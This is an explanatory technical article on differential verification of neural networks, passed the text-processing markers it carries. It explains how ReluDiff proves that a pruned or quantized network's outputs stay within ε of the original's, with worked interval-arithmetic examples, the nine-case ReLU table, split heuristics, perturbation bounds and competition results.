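# Differential verification of neural networks: proving that two similar networks give nearly the same output

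## Proving that two networks nearly agree

Differential verification is a family of methods for proving that two neural networks with the same architecture and slightly different weights give nearly the same output on every input in a given region. The first such tool, ReluDiff, dates from January 2020, and the need for it arose from compressing trained networks.

Many networks are too large or too slow for the machines that have to run them, so engineers shrink them. They prune a network by setting some of its weights to zero, quantize it by storing the weights at lower precision, and often retrain it afterwards to recover accuracy. Networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider work under strict real-time limits, which is why Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) chose pruned versions of them as a test case in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. The usual evidence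 that the smaller network still works is its accuracy on a test set. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) objected in *ReluDiff* that such evidence raises confidence but guarantees nothing about untested inputs. Tests can find an input on which the two networks disagree, but they cannot rule one out, since there are far too many inputs to try. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels allow 256^784 different inputs. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, show that a network can fail on an input very close to one it handles correctly.

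Comparing two networks also makes it easier to state what should be proved. Nobody can write down in full what an image classifier should do, but it is easy to require that a new network behave like the old one. The proof doesn't show that the original network is correct, so if the original gives a pilot the wrong advice, a faithful copy will too.

### What the proof claims

A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y). Here f is the original network and f' is the modified one. They have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer, so each neuron in f corresponds to the neuron at the same position in f'. Only the weights differ. Pruned networks also fit this description, because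 a pruned edge is an edge with weight zero, and *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) treats a deleted neuron as one whose incoming weights are all zero. The method does not handle a modified network with fewer layers.

The claim concerns an input region X, usually a box that gives each input its own interval. For an image classifier the box might contain every image whose pixels differ from those of one chosen image by at most a small amount. The networks are epsilon-equivalent on X if

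|f'(x) - f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

When a network has several outputs, one can measure the difference with a norm, as Teuber and colleagues do, or check a single output, as ReluDiff does with the score of the target class. The definition has hardly changed since. *SimCert* (2026), a paper on certifying compressed networks, only replaces < with ≤. How strict a given ε is depends on the scale of the outputs. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark in this field, is a set of small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Their scores lie between -0.5 and 0.5, so any two of them would satisfy an ε above 1. A different property, Top-1 equivalence, requires only that both networks predict the same class.

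Deciding epsilon-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, the same class of difficulty as proving a property of one network. Once someone has found an input that violates equivalence, it is easy to confirm the violation by running both networks on that input and comparing their outputs. Nobody knows an efficient general procedure for proving that no such input exists, and practical tools work with approximations.

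Those approximations have to be sound. A method is sound if it never proves a false claim, though it may fail to prove a true one. Bounds are sound if the lower bound is at or below f(x) and the upper bound is at or above it for every x in the region. A method is complete if it settles every question given enough time. A sound but incomplete tool can therefore return "verified" or give up, and if it gives up, the networks may or may not agree.

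### Bounding a single network

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic: replace each input by the interval it ranges over and push intervals through the network. Adding two intervals adds their ends. Multiplying by a constant multiplies the ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. Subtraction pairs the worst with the worst:

[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c].

Paulsen and colleagues show how loose the bounds from interval subtraction can be, using the functions f(x) = 2.1x and f'(x) = 2x on the interval [-1, 1]. Since f ranges over [-2.1, 2.1] and f' over [-2, 2], interval subtraction bounds f(x) - f'(x) by [-4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within [-0.1, 0.1]. Reaching 4.1 would require x = 1 in f and x = -1 in f' at the same time.

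Symbolic intervals avoid the mistake by keeping the bounds as linear expressions in the inputs. The two functions become [2.1x, 2.1x] and [2x, 2x], and their difference is [0.1x, 0.1x]. Inserting the range of x then gives exactly [-0.1, 0.1]. This last step, called concretization, replaces an expression with its smallest or largest value and discards the dependence on x. It loses no precision here because it comes after the subtraction.

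ReLU forces concretization earlier. A neuron is stable if its input keeps the same sign across the whole region. If the input is positive, the neuron is active and the expression passes through unchanged; if it is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. An unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign within the region, has a kinked output that no single linear expression matches. If we apply a ReLU to each of the two functions above, both neurons are unstable on [-1, 1]. Concretizing their outputs gives [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and subtracting these intervals gives [-2, 2.1]. The true difference is 0 for negative x and 0.1x for positive x, so it lies in [0, 0.1].

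A gentler treatment keeps a slope. Let y be the linear expression that enters the ReLU, and let it range from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) lies on or above the ReLU over that whole range, and its equation is

u(y - l)/(u - l).

This bound is linear in the inputs because y is. Paulsen and Wang compute it for y = 1.9x1 - 1.9x2 with both inputs in [-2, 2], where l = -7.6 and u = 7.6, and get 0.95x1 - 0.95x2 + 3.8. Concretization would have given the constant 7.6 instead. The parallel line through the origin, uy/(u - l), is a lower bound.

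For the pair 2.1x and 2x, the sloped lines bound ReLU(2.1x) between 1.05x and 1.05x + 1.05, and ReLU(2x) between x and x + 1. Subtracting these bounds places the difference in [-1.05, 1.1]. This interval is about half as wide as the concretized result but still more than twenty times as wide as the true range.

Cutting the input region at zero, which is called input splitting, removes the error. On [-1, 0] both neurons are inactive and the difference is 0. On [0, 1] both are active and the difference is 0.1x. The union, [0, 0.1], is exact. For ReLU networks, enough splits bring the result arbitrarily close to the exact range, but how much each split helps depends on which input is split. Paulsen and colleagues give the example ReLU(5x1) + ReLU(2x2) - ReLU(x2), with x1 in [1, 3] and x2 in [-1, 1]. Without splitting, the analysis gives [4, 17]. Splitting x1 doesn't change this, because the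 neuron that x1 feeds is already stable. Splitting x2 tightens the range to [5, 16]. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a tool can tolerate some bad choices. With 784 pixels, halving every input once would produce 2^784 boxes.

### Reusing a single-network tool

By 2020 several tools could do all this for one network. ReluVal (2018) propagated symbolic intervals, replaced them with numeric bounds at unstable neurons, and split the range of the input that most influenced the output. Neurify, published by the same group later that year, got tighter bounds by using sloped lines at those neurons instead. DeepPoly (2019) also bounded each neuron with linear expressions, but it is incomplete, and if it fails to prove a property, running it longer does not help. There are two obvious ways to apply such tools to a pair of networks.

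One method, separate bounding, runs a verifier on f and f' separately and subtracts their output ranges. If f lies in [L, U] and f' in [L', U'], the difference f' - f must lie in [L' - U, U' - L]. Paulsen and colleagues tried this on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output, and made f' by rounding the weights to whole numbers. With x1 in [4, 6] and x2 in [1, 5], ReluVal's output ranges gave a difference of [-25.76, 22.93], which they call too large to be useful. The subtraction doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same x.

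The other approach is to build a merged network that takes x once, runs f and f' side by side and subtracts their outputs to compute f'(x) - f(x). The shared input now appears in the symbolic expressions, which ought to help. On the toy example, ReluVal's forward pass bounds f between -1.2x1 - 1.1x2 and -1.1x1 - x2 + 19.53, and f' between -x1 - x2 and -x1 - x2 + 20. The difference f' - f then lies between 0.1x1 - 19.53 and 0.2x1 + 0.1x2 + 20. The terms in x1 and x2 nearly cancel, but the constants, which come from the unstable neurons that ReluVal concretized, do not. Although 19.53 and 20 are almost equal, interval subtraction always pairs the upper bound of one network with the lower bound of the other, so the two constants are never subtracted from each other. Paulsen and colleagues give the final interval as [-21.36, 19.13], which fits these rounded expressions if the difference is taken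 as f - f'. The interval is about 40 wide in either order.

This approach is still imprecise when the bounds are sloped lines. In the *NeuroDiff* paper, Paulsen and Wang bound a similar toy pair as Neurify does, with both inputs in [-2, 2]. The two networks have nearly identical lower bounds, -0.94x1 - 0.62x2 - 6.51 and -0.94x1 - 0.44x2 - 6.75, and nearly identical upper bounds, but the resulting bound on their difference is still [-21.83, 21.12].

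At any fixed x, the interval [L' - U, U' - L] has width (U' - L') + (U - L), which is the slack in the bounds on f' plus the slack in the bounds on f. This width does not depend on how close the networks are, and even when they are identical it is twice the slack of one. As a result, neither ReluVal nor DeepPoly managed to prove that a network agrees with itself.

Splitting can in principle remove the merged network's slack, since none remains once every neuron is stable. This takes a great many splits unless the network or region is very small.

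### Single-network verifiers in 2026

Verification tools have improved enormously since these experiments. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and that a newcomer, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. The benchmark networks have between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The best tools propagate linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound, a search that divides a hard problem into cases, bounds each case and drops those it has proved. On larger networks, the search usually splits on unstable ReLUs, treating each as active in one branch and inactive in the other, which avoids splitting the ranges of hundreds of inputs. A program can still give wrong answers when its underlying method is sound.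 The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN.

Better bounds on single networks have also reduced the merged network's disadvantage since 2020, at least on small networks, but differential verification still proves more problems. When Teuber and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on epsilon-equivalence problems for ACAS Xu networks, it proved 121, compared with 150 for VeryDiff, their own differential tool. On digit classifiers, it proved about half as many as VeryDiff.

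Part of the remaining difficulty is how users specify the problem. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems, originally assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone with two networks had to merge them first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging keeps a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that nobody deploys the merged file. Their new version accepts several networks in one problem and lets the user declare one "isomorphic-to" another.

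The 2026 competition already had a benchmark of this kind, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, with 50 problems on ACAS Xu networks, although the organisers had not yet received a description of it when they wrote their report. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum 100 points on each of that track's six benchmarks, so no tool beat it on any of them. PyRAT, which came third, handled the new multi-network problems with zonotopes (sets defined by a centre and a list of weighted directions) that record relations between networks. VeryDiff and its predecessors did not enter, so the result does not show how a general verifier now compares with a tool that tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer.

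## ReluDiff: bounding differences neuron by neuron (2020)

ReluDiff bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons in f and f'. It starts with the first layer, uses those bounds to calculate the bounds for the second, and continues layer by layer to the output. A merged network instead subtracts only at the end, after every unstable neuron in both networks has loosened the bounds. Paulsen and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Software Engineering in July 2020, and the conference programme marks their software as reusable.

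For each pair of neurons, let n be the input to the ReLU in f and n' the input to the paired ReLU in f'. Their difference is d = n' - n. The outputs are a = ReLU(n) and a' = ReLU(n'), and their difference is z = a' - a. ReluDiff keeps a symbolic interval for each of n, n' and d, and then for each of a, a' and z. At each layer of the forward pass, the weights turn the previous layer's z's into d's, and the ReLUs then turn the d's into z's.

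### Carrying a difference through the weights

Take a single edge between two layers, with weight w in f and w' in f'. It contributes wa to a sum in the original network and w'a' to the paired sum in the modified network. Adding and subtracting w'a brings out the difference z:

w'a' - wa = (w'a' - w'a) + (w'a - wa) = w'z + (w' - w)a.

The edge multiplies the old difference by the modified weight and adds the original activation times the weight change. Summing over all edges into a neuron gives its d. For a whole layer,

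d = W'z + (W' - W)a,

where each row of W holds the weights into one neuron. Paulsen and colleagues leave biases out of their formulas. If the bias changes as well, its change b' - b is one more constant to add.

Both networks receive the same x, so z is zero at the input layer and d = (W' - W)x at the first hidden layer. This expression is exact and linear in the inputs, however large the neurons' own values are.

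The mirror-image formula, d = Wz + (W' - W)a', is equally correct, but an implementation has to use one of the two consistently. Combining the original weights with the original activations drops the term (W' - W)z, which makes the bounds unsound.

The formula is exact for each input x. Replacing z and a with intervals introduces slack, because interval arithmetic allows z to take its largest value while a takes its smallest, even if no input produces both. Symbolic bounds avoid some of this slack.

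The toy network from the previous section shows the first step. Its two first-layer neurons compute 1.9x1 - 2.1x2 and 1.1x1 + x2. Rounding turns them into 2x1 - 2x2 and x1 + x2. With x1 in [4, 6] and x2 in [1, 5], the differences are:

- for the first pair, d = 0.1x1 + 0.1x2, which lies in [0.5, 1.1];
- for the second pair, d = -0.1x1, which lies in [-0.6, -0.4].

Bounding the two networks separately would give a far wider interval here. The first neuron ranges over [-2.9, 9.3] in f and [-2, 10] in f', and subtracting the interval for f from the interval for f' gives [-11.3, 12.9].

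### Nine cases at the ReLU

The ReLU step depends on the state of both neurons. Each can be always off, always on or unstable, which makes nine combinations.

In the table, lower-case letters stand for linear expressions in the inputs, and capitals stand for the numbers that concretization produces from them. The value n lies between the expressions l and u, where L is the smallest value of l on the input region and U is the largest value of u. The bounds on n' use the same letters with a prime. The difference d lies between the expressions p and q, and between the numbers P and Q. A neuron of f is always off if U ≤ 0, always on if L > 0, and unstable otherwise.

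ReluDiff bounds the outputs a and a' just as ReluVal does, so an unstable neuron of f gets the concrete interval [0, U]. What is new is the treatment of z:

| Neuron in f | Neuron in f' | z by subtracting the two outputs | Bound on z in ReluDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always off | always off | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| always off | always on | [l', u'] | [l', u'] |
| always off | unstable | [0, U'] | [0, U'] |
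| always on | always off | [-u, -l] | [-u, -l] |
| always on | always on | [l' - u, u' - l] | [p, q] |
| always on | unstable | [-u, U' - l] | [max(-U, P), max(-L, Q)] |
| unstable | always off | [-U, 0] | [-U, 0] |
| unstable | always on | [l' - U, u'] | [min(L', P), min(U', Q)] |
| unstable | unstable | [-U, U'] | if P ≥ 0: [0, Q]; if Q ≤ 0: [max(P, -U), 0]; otherwise: [max(P, -U), U'] |

In the five rows where at least one neuron is always off, that neuron's output is zero, so z is the other neuron's output, with a minus sign if that output belongs to f. These rows don't use the difference d.

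If both neurons are always on, the ReLUs leave the difference unchanged, and it stays in symbolic form. In the toy network, the second pair of neurons ranges over [5.4, 11.6] and [5, 11], so both are always on. Therefore z keeps the expression -0.1x1, which can still cancel against other terms in x1 in the next layer.

### Rewriting the difference

The three rows that remain have at least one unstable neuron and no neuron that is always off. Subtracting the outputs there would repeat the error of separate bounding on a small scale. Paulsen and colleagues instead use d to eliminate one of the two neurons, which they can do in two ways:

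z = ReLU(n + d) - ReLU(n)

z = ReLU(n') - ReLU(n' - d).

The gain comes from the interval for d, which is usually much narrower than the intervals for n and n'. As a function of n and d, z has four linear pieces:

- z = d if n and n' are both positive;
- z = -n if only n is positive;
- z = n' if only n' is positive;
- z = 0 if neither is positive.

Suppose the neuron in f is always on and its partner is unstable. Then n is positive, and only the pieces d and -n can occur. The piece d applies when n + d ≥ 0, which is the same as d ≥ -n. The piece -n applies when d < -n. In both situations z is the larger of the two, so

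z = max(-n, d).

The maximum of two intervals [a, b] and [c, e] is [max(a, c), max(b, e)]. Since -n lies in [-U, -L] and d in [P, Q], the table's entry follows.

For example, suppose n lies in [1, 3] and d in [-2, -0.5], so n' lies in [-1, 2.5]. Subtracting the output intervals puts z between 0 - 3 = -3 and 2.5 - 1 = 1.5. The identity puts z between max(-3, -2) = -2 and max(-1, -0.5) = -0.5. This second interval is a third as wide and lies entirely below zero, so the modified neuron's output is always lower.

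If f' has the always-on neuron and f the unstable one, the argument runs the same way with the second formula. Now n' is positive, and z is d when n' ≥ d and n' when n' < d. It is always the smaller of the two:

z = min(n', d).

The drawback of these identities is that they give plain numbers as bounds, whereas subtraction would have kept an expression in x in some bounds. Paulsen and colleagues accept this because the identities' bounds are almost always tighter than those from subtraction, even when the subtracted bounds are symbolic.

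### Two unstable neurons

When both neurons are unstable, all four pieces are possible, and the sign of d decides what can be proved.

If P ≥ 0, the modified neuron's input is never below the original's. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so z cannot be negative and its lower bound is 0. Its upper bound is Q, because z is either d, 0, or n' with n not positive, and in the last case n' = n + d is at most d. If Q ≤ 0, the same argument with the signs reversed gives an upper bound of 0. The lower bound is then the larger of P and -U. The difference z is never below d, and it is never below -U because the modified neuron's output is at least zero.

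If d can have either sign, the lower bound is again max(P, -U), but the upper bound in the printed algorithm is U', the largest value of the modified neuron, regardless of d. For two unstable neurons that range over roughly [-10, 10] and never differ by more than 0.01, the algorithm bounds the output difference by [-0.01, 10].

In a footnote to the case P ≥ 0, Paulsen and colleagues mention a tighter upper bound, min(Q, U'), which they had not yet proved when they submitted the paper. They refer back to this footnote for the case where d can have either sign. The preprint's appendix contains short proofs for both cases. Q is an upper bound because every piece of z is at most d or at most 0, and U' is an upper bound because z is the modified neuron's output minus something that is at least zero.

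With the tighter bound, the two neurons in the example get [-0.01, 0.01], an interval 500 times narrower. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, so differences of either sign should be common. A programmer who follows the printed table row by row should therefore replace U' in its last entry with min(Q, U').

Even the tighter bounds are concrete, and the analysis loses the dependence of d on the input at every unstable pair. In the later *NeuroDiff*, Paulsen and Wang picture z as a surface above the plane of n and d. ReluDiff encloses this surface between two horizontal planes, while NeuroDiff uses tilted ones.

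### The toy network, continued

The first pair in the toy network is unstable in both networks, and its d lies in [0.5, 1.1]. P is positive, so z lies in [0, 1.1]. This interval is exact because z is 0 at x1 = 4 and x2 = 5, where both neurons are off, and 1.1 at x1 = 6 and x2 = 5, where both are on.

The next layer uses both terms of the weight formula. Suppose an edge leaves this first neuron with weight 2.1 in f and 2 in f'. Its contribution to the next difference is

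2 · [0, 1.1] - 0.1 · [0, 9.3] = [0, 2.2] + [-0.93, 0] = [-0.93, 2.2].

Bounding the two edges separately gives 2 · [0, 10] - 2.1 · [0, 9.3], which is [-19.53, 20]. The endpoints are the two constants that did not cancel in the merged network.

The true range of this contribution, 2a' - 2.1a, is about [0, 2.11]. The computed upper bound of 2.2 is close, but the lower bound is too low by 0.93 because the interval calculation combines a = 9.3 with z = 0. The original neuron reaches 9.3 only at x1 = 6 and x2 = 1, where z is 0.7. Once the method has replaced z and a with numeric intervals, it can no longer rule out that combination, and later layers multiply the error by their own weights.

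After the second hidden layer and the output layer, Paulsen and colleagues bound the output difference within [-0.53, 6.81]. The table compares this interval with those from the two other approaches on the same network and input region, each after a single forward pass.

| Method | Bound on the output difference | Width | Smallest ε it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounding with ReluVal | [-25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 | just above 25.76 |
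| Merged network with ReluVal | [-21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 | just above 21.36 |
| ReluDiff | [-0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 | just above 6.81 |

### Choosing which input to split

One forward pass over the whole input region cannot prove an ε smaller than 6.81, so ReluDiff splits the region along one input at a time. ReluVal splits on the input with the most influence on a network's output. Paulsen and colleagues argue that this is the wrong choice for bounding a difference, because an input can strongly affect both outputs while barely changing the gap between them.

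ReluDiff uses the gradient instead. The derivative of f' - f with respect to an input is the derivative of f' minus the derivative of f. Each derivative can change within a region as ReLUs switch on or off, so ReluDiff computes an interval for each.

The calculation runs backwards through one network at a time. It begins at the last hidden layer, where the output's gradient with respect to each neuron is that neuron's weight into the output. Two operations then alternate until the calculation reaches the inputs:

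1. Pass through the ReLU. If the neuron is always on, its gradient interval stays as it is. If it is always off, the interval becomes [0, 0]. If it is unstable, the slope of the ReLU may be 0 or 1, so the interval grows just enough to include 0.
2. Pass through the weights. For each neuron in the layer before, multiply the gradient intervals of the neurons it feeds by the connecting weights, swap the ends where a weight is negative, and add the results.

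The forward pass records the state of every neuron in both networks, so the backward pass needs no new analysis. Running the backward pass once on f and once on f' gives two interval gradients, and interval subtraction gives their difference.

That subtraction has the same weakness as separate bounding, but the weakness matters much less here because the gradients only determine where to cut the region. Every way of cutting it gives a sound result, so a poor choice only makes verification slower.

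A steep gradient matters little if the input barely varies. Paulsen and colleagues therefore split the interval of the input with the largest smear value, a quantity from the literature on interval search. They define it as the width of the input's interval times the upper bound of its gradient difference. Taken literally, this definition gives zero for a gradient difference of [-1, 0], although such an input may matter a lot. Their worked example uses the bound with the larger absolute value, and an implementation should do the same.

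The example has two inputs, x1 in [0, 1.5] and x2 in [-0.5, 0.5], and two hidden neurons. In f, one neuron is always on and has output weight 1, and the other is unstable and has output weight -1. The backward pass starts with the intervals [1, 1] and [-1, -1]. The ReLU step leaves the first unchanged and widens the second to [-1, 0]. Multiplying by the incoming weights gives a gradient of exactly 1.1 for x1 and between -0.5 and 0 for x2.

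ReluVal's rule would now compare 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 with 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and cut x1. But the two networks differ most in the weight on the edge that leaves x2. Repeating the backward pass on f' and subtracting the gradients of f from those of f' gives a difference of 0.1 for x1 and [-1, 0.5] for x2. The smear values are then 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 and 1 × 1 = 1, so ReluDiff cuts x2. Cutting x1 would not help, because its gradient is a single number in both networks and its effect on the difference is therefore already exactly linear.

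The example compares ReluDiff with ReluVal's rule applied to f alone. If ReluVal runs on the merged network, its backward pass computes the gradient of f' - f with the same interval rules as ReluDiff. It gets the same gradient difference, so it should rank the inputs much as ReluDiff does. ReluDiff's main advantage over running ReluVal on the merged network must therefore come from the forward pass.

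The smear value also measures how much an input influences the output difference, not how loose the bound is. A third input with a gradient difference of exactly 3 over a wide interval would have a high smear value, and ReluDiff would cut it, but the cut would not tighten the bound, for the same reason as with x1. Paulsen and colleagues acknowledge that the best known rules for choosing cuts are all heuristics. They designed theirs for control systems with few inputs, and they leave open whether halving one input at a time is always an effective way to refine the analysis in other applications.

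### Verdicts and rounding

The whole procedure is a loop over boxes, starting with the full input region:

1. Run the forward pass on the box. If the bound on the output difference lies within [-ε, ε], the box is finished.
2. Otherwise, pick a fixed number of concrete inputs and run both networks on them. If the outputs for any of these inputs differ by ε or more, stop.
3. If no such input turns up, run the backward pass, halve the interval of the chosen input, and return both halves to step 1.

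ReluDiff returns "verified" when every box is finished, "falsified" when step 2 finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it reaches its computing limit first. Sampling can avoid a lot of work, because without it the loop would keep cutting a region that contains a counterexample until time ran out. In tests by Paulsen and colleagues, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each.

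Computers add another source of error because they store numbers with limited precision, so each addition or multiplication may round the result slightly up or down. Over thousands of operations, these errors could push a computed upper bound below the true maximum, and the tool might then "prove" something false. ReluDiff prevents this with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed interval always contains the exact one. The weight change W' - W needs the same treatment, since subtracting two stored weights can also require rounding.

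Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but the proof still treats f and f' as functions on real numbers. A device that runs f' adds its own rounding errors, which the bound on f' - f does not cover. These errors are probably tiny compared with the effect of the weight change if the device stores 16-bit weights but computes in 32 bits. They are larger if it also computes in 16 bits, because every layer then rounds its results more coarsely.

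## Why the bound is tight when the weights barely change

ReluDiff computes the difference entering a layer as d = W'z + (W' - W)a, where z is the difference between the two networks' outputs from the previous layer and a is the first network's output from that layer. Since z is zero at the input, any difference at the output starts as a weight change in some layer, and its size depends on how much the later layers amplify it.

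### A recurrence for the largest difference

Number the layers from 1 up to the output and let layer 0 be the input. The argument needs four quantities:

- δ_k is the largest |a' - a| for any pair of neurons in layer k and any x in the input region.
- α_k is the largest |a| for any neuron in layer k of the original network, again over the whole region.
- ΔW_k is the weight change W'_k - W_k.
- ‖W‖, the norm of a weight matrix, is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron.

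If no number in a list is larger than δ in size, a weighted sum of the list is at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. The difference entering the ReLUs of layer k is therefore at most ‖W'_k‖ δ_{k-1} + ‖ΔW_k‖ α_{k-1}. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. Two positive inputs pass through unchanged, and a negative input moves up to 0, which can only bring the pair closer together. Inputs of 3 and -2 are 5 apart, for example, and the outputs 3 and 0 are 3 apart. This gives the recurrence

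δ_k ≤ ‖W'_k‖ δ_{k-1} + ‖ΔW_k‖ α_{k-1}, with δ_0 = 0.

If the biases change too, the largest bias change in the layer is added to the right-hand side. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) includes the same constant in its difference formula, which uses zonotopes instead of intervals.

Unrolling the recurrence over three layers gives

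δ_3 ≤ ‖ΔW_3‖ α_2 + ‖W'_3‖ ‖ΔW_2‖ α_1 + ‖W'_3‖ ‖W'_2‖ ‖ΔW_1‖ α_0.

Each term multiplies the weight change of one layer by the activations entering that layer and by the norms of all later layers. Halving every weight change roughly halves the bound, and the bound is zero if no weights change.

For example, suppose that every matrix in both networks has norm 2, that the inputs have norm at most 1, and that each weight change has norm 0.001. The activations are then at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 after the first four layers, and the differences between the two networks' activations are at most 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.032. The last difference is 0.2% of 16, the largest output the norms allow. Each layer's weights change by 0.05%, and over four layers these relative changes add up to 0.2%.

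This way of bounding a weight change is older than differential verification. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, used it to study why trained networks do well on new data, for which they needed to know how far a small change in the weights can move the output. They measured vectors by their ordinary length and matrices by the most they can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network with m layers, no biases and inputs of length at most B, they proved

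|f'(x) - f(x)| ≤ e · B · (‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_m‖) · (‖ΔW_1‖/‖W_1‖ + ⋯ + ‖ΔW_m‖/‖W_m‖).

The bound holds if no layer's relative change exceeds 1/m. The factor e, about 2.72, allows for the modified weights being slightly larger than the original ones. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) contains a similar bound in the maximum norm, for changes confined to a chosen set of layers. Layers outside the set add no term to the bound, but they still amplify changes made in earlier layers.

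The recurrence shows how the difference scales, but the bound it gives is too loose to be a useful certificate. For seven weight matrices, as many as an ACAS Xu network has, each with norm 10, and inputs of size at most 1, the norms limit outputs only to ten million. If each layer changes by 0.1%, the bound on the difference is about 70,000, while real ACAS Xu scores stay between -0.5 and 0.5. The bound covers the case where every weight pushes in the worst direction at every layer, which no actual input achieves.

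ReluDiff does the same calculation neuron by neuron. It keeps the sign of each weight, ignores neuron pairs that are always off, and lets terms in the same input cancel as long as the neurons stay on. This makes its bounds much narrower, but they also grow with depth. Paulsen and colleagues note that approximation error grows quickly, sometimes exponentially, as it passes through a network.

### Where the slack goes

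ReluDiff's intervals for the activations are as loose as ReluVal's, but this loosens the final bound only slightly because the formula multiplies a by the weight change. Suppose the computed range of an activation is 10 units too wide in both networks, and the next edge has weight 0.5 in f and 0.4995 in f'. Bounding the networks separately adds about 5 units of slack for each, or about 10 in total. ReluDiff adds 0.005 from the activation, plus half of any slack in its bound on z.

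A one-neuron example shows what happens as the weight change shrinks. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) and f'(x) = ReLU(wx) on [-1, 1], with w slightly above 1. Both neurons are unstable. The table gives the bounds on f' - f after one forward pass. For the upper bound on a pair of unstable neurons, "as printed" means U' and "tighter" means min(Q, U').

| w | True range | ReluVal, merged network | ReluDiff as printed | ReluDiff, tighter |
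|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | [0, 0.1] | [-1, 1.1] | [-0.1, 1.1] | [-0.1, 0.1] |
| 1.01 | [0, 0.01] | [-1, 1.01] | [-0.01, 1.01] | [-0.01, 0.01] |
| 1.001 | [0, 0.001] | [-1, 1.001] | [-0.001, 1.001] | [-0.001, 0.001] |
| 1 | [0, 0] | [-1, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

ReluVal's interval never gets narrower than 2. The interval from the tighter version of ReluDiff shrinks in proportion to the weight change, as the recurrence implies, but it stays twice as wide as the true range in every row except the last. A smaller weight change therefore makes the interval small compared with a fixed ε, which is all a proof needs, without making the bound more accurate in relative terms.

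The printed upper bound stays near 1 until w reaches exactly 1, so the recurrence describes ReluDiff's computed bounds only under the tighter rule. The ReLU difference z always lies between 0 and d, and an implementation can use this to make the recurrence hold for every pair. It intersects each entry of the nine-case table with the interval from min(P, 0) to max(Q, 0), where P and Q are the numerical bounds on d. The computed bounds then satisfy the recurrence in all nine cases, with the computed activation bounds in place of the true α.

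### Two identical networks

The last row of the table is a small version of a test that Paulsen and colleagues ran on full networks. They compared a network with an exact copy of itself and tried to prove with each tool that the outputs agree. ReluDiff proved agreement to within an arbitrarily small ε in less than a second, with a single forward pass. ReluVal timed out after several hours on the merged network, and DeepPoly could not prove it.

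When all the weight changes are zero, ReluDiff's formula gives d = [0, 0] for the first layer. Each ReLU turns this into z = [0, 0], so the next layer has no difference to carry forward and none to add. Even the printed algorithm handles this correctly, because it treats [0, 0] as a difference that is never negative, and its upper bound for that case is tight.

With enough splits, ReluVal would eventually find a proof, but DeepPoly does not split. In the one-neuron example, even parallel sloped lines only show that each copy's output lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so DeepPoly's bound on the difference stays at [-0.5, 0.5] however long it runs.

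The test exposes a weakness in the two older tools, but it is easy for ReluDiff, and comparing the two weight files would settle the question just as well. ReluDiff's success also depends on the copy having its neurons in the same order. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged but pairs each of them with the wrong neuron in the other network, which makes the weight change large.

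### How small the 16-bit change is

For the main experiments, Paulsen and colleagues made every modified network by truncating the original's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. The 16-bit format keeps 10 binary digits after the leading 1, where the 32-bit format keeps 23, so truncation changes a weight by less than one part in 1,024, or about 0.1%. A weight of 0.2, for example, becomes about 0.19995. Weights smaller than about 0.00006 can change by a larger percentage, but they move by less than 0.00000006.

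In the toy network, rounding to whole numbers changed weights by as much as 5% and 9%, roughly 50 to 90 times the largest change truncation can cause.

Truncation makes ‖ΔW_k‖ at most about ‖W_k‖/1,024 in every layer, so the relative changes of an ACAS Xu network's seven matrices add up to less than 0.7%. The experiments set the tolerance ε to 0.05 for ACAS Xu scores, which span a range of 1, and to 1 for the digit classifiers, whose scores are typically between -10 and 10. Both tolerances are 5% of the range. The recurrence alone would solve all these problems if the largest output the norms allow were close to the real scores, but that output is usually far larger, so the tool is still needed.

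### What ReluDiff proved

The 842 problems involve 49 networks, and each problem had a 30-minute limit. Paulsen and colleagues used their own program to build merged networks, on which they ran ReluVal and DeepPoly. Tools that could run in parallel used up to ten threads.

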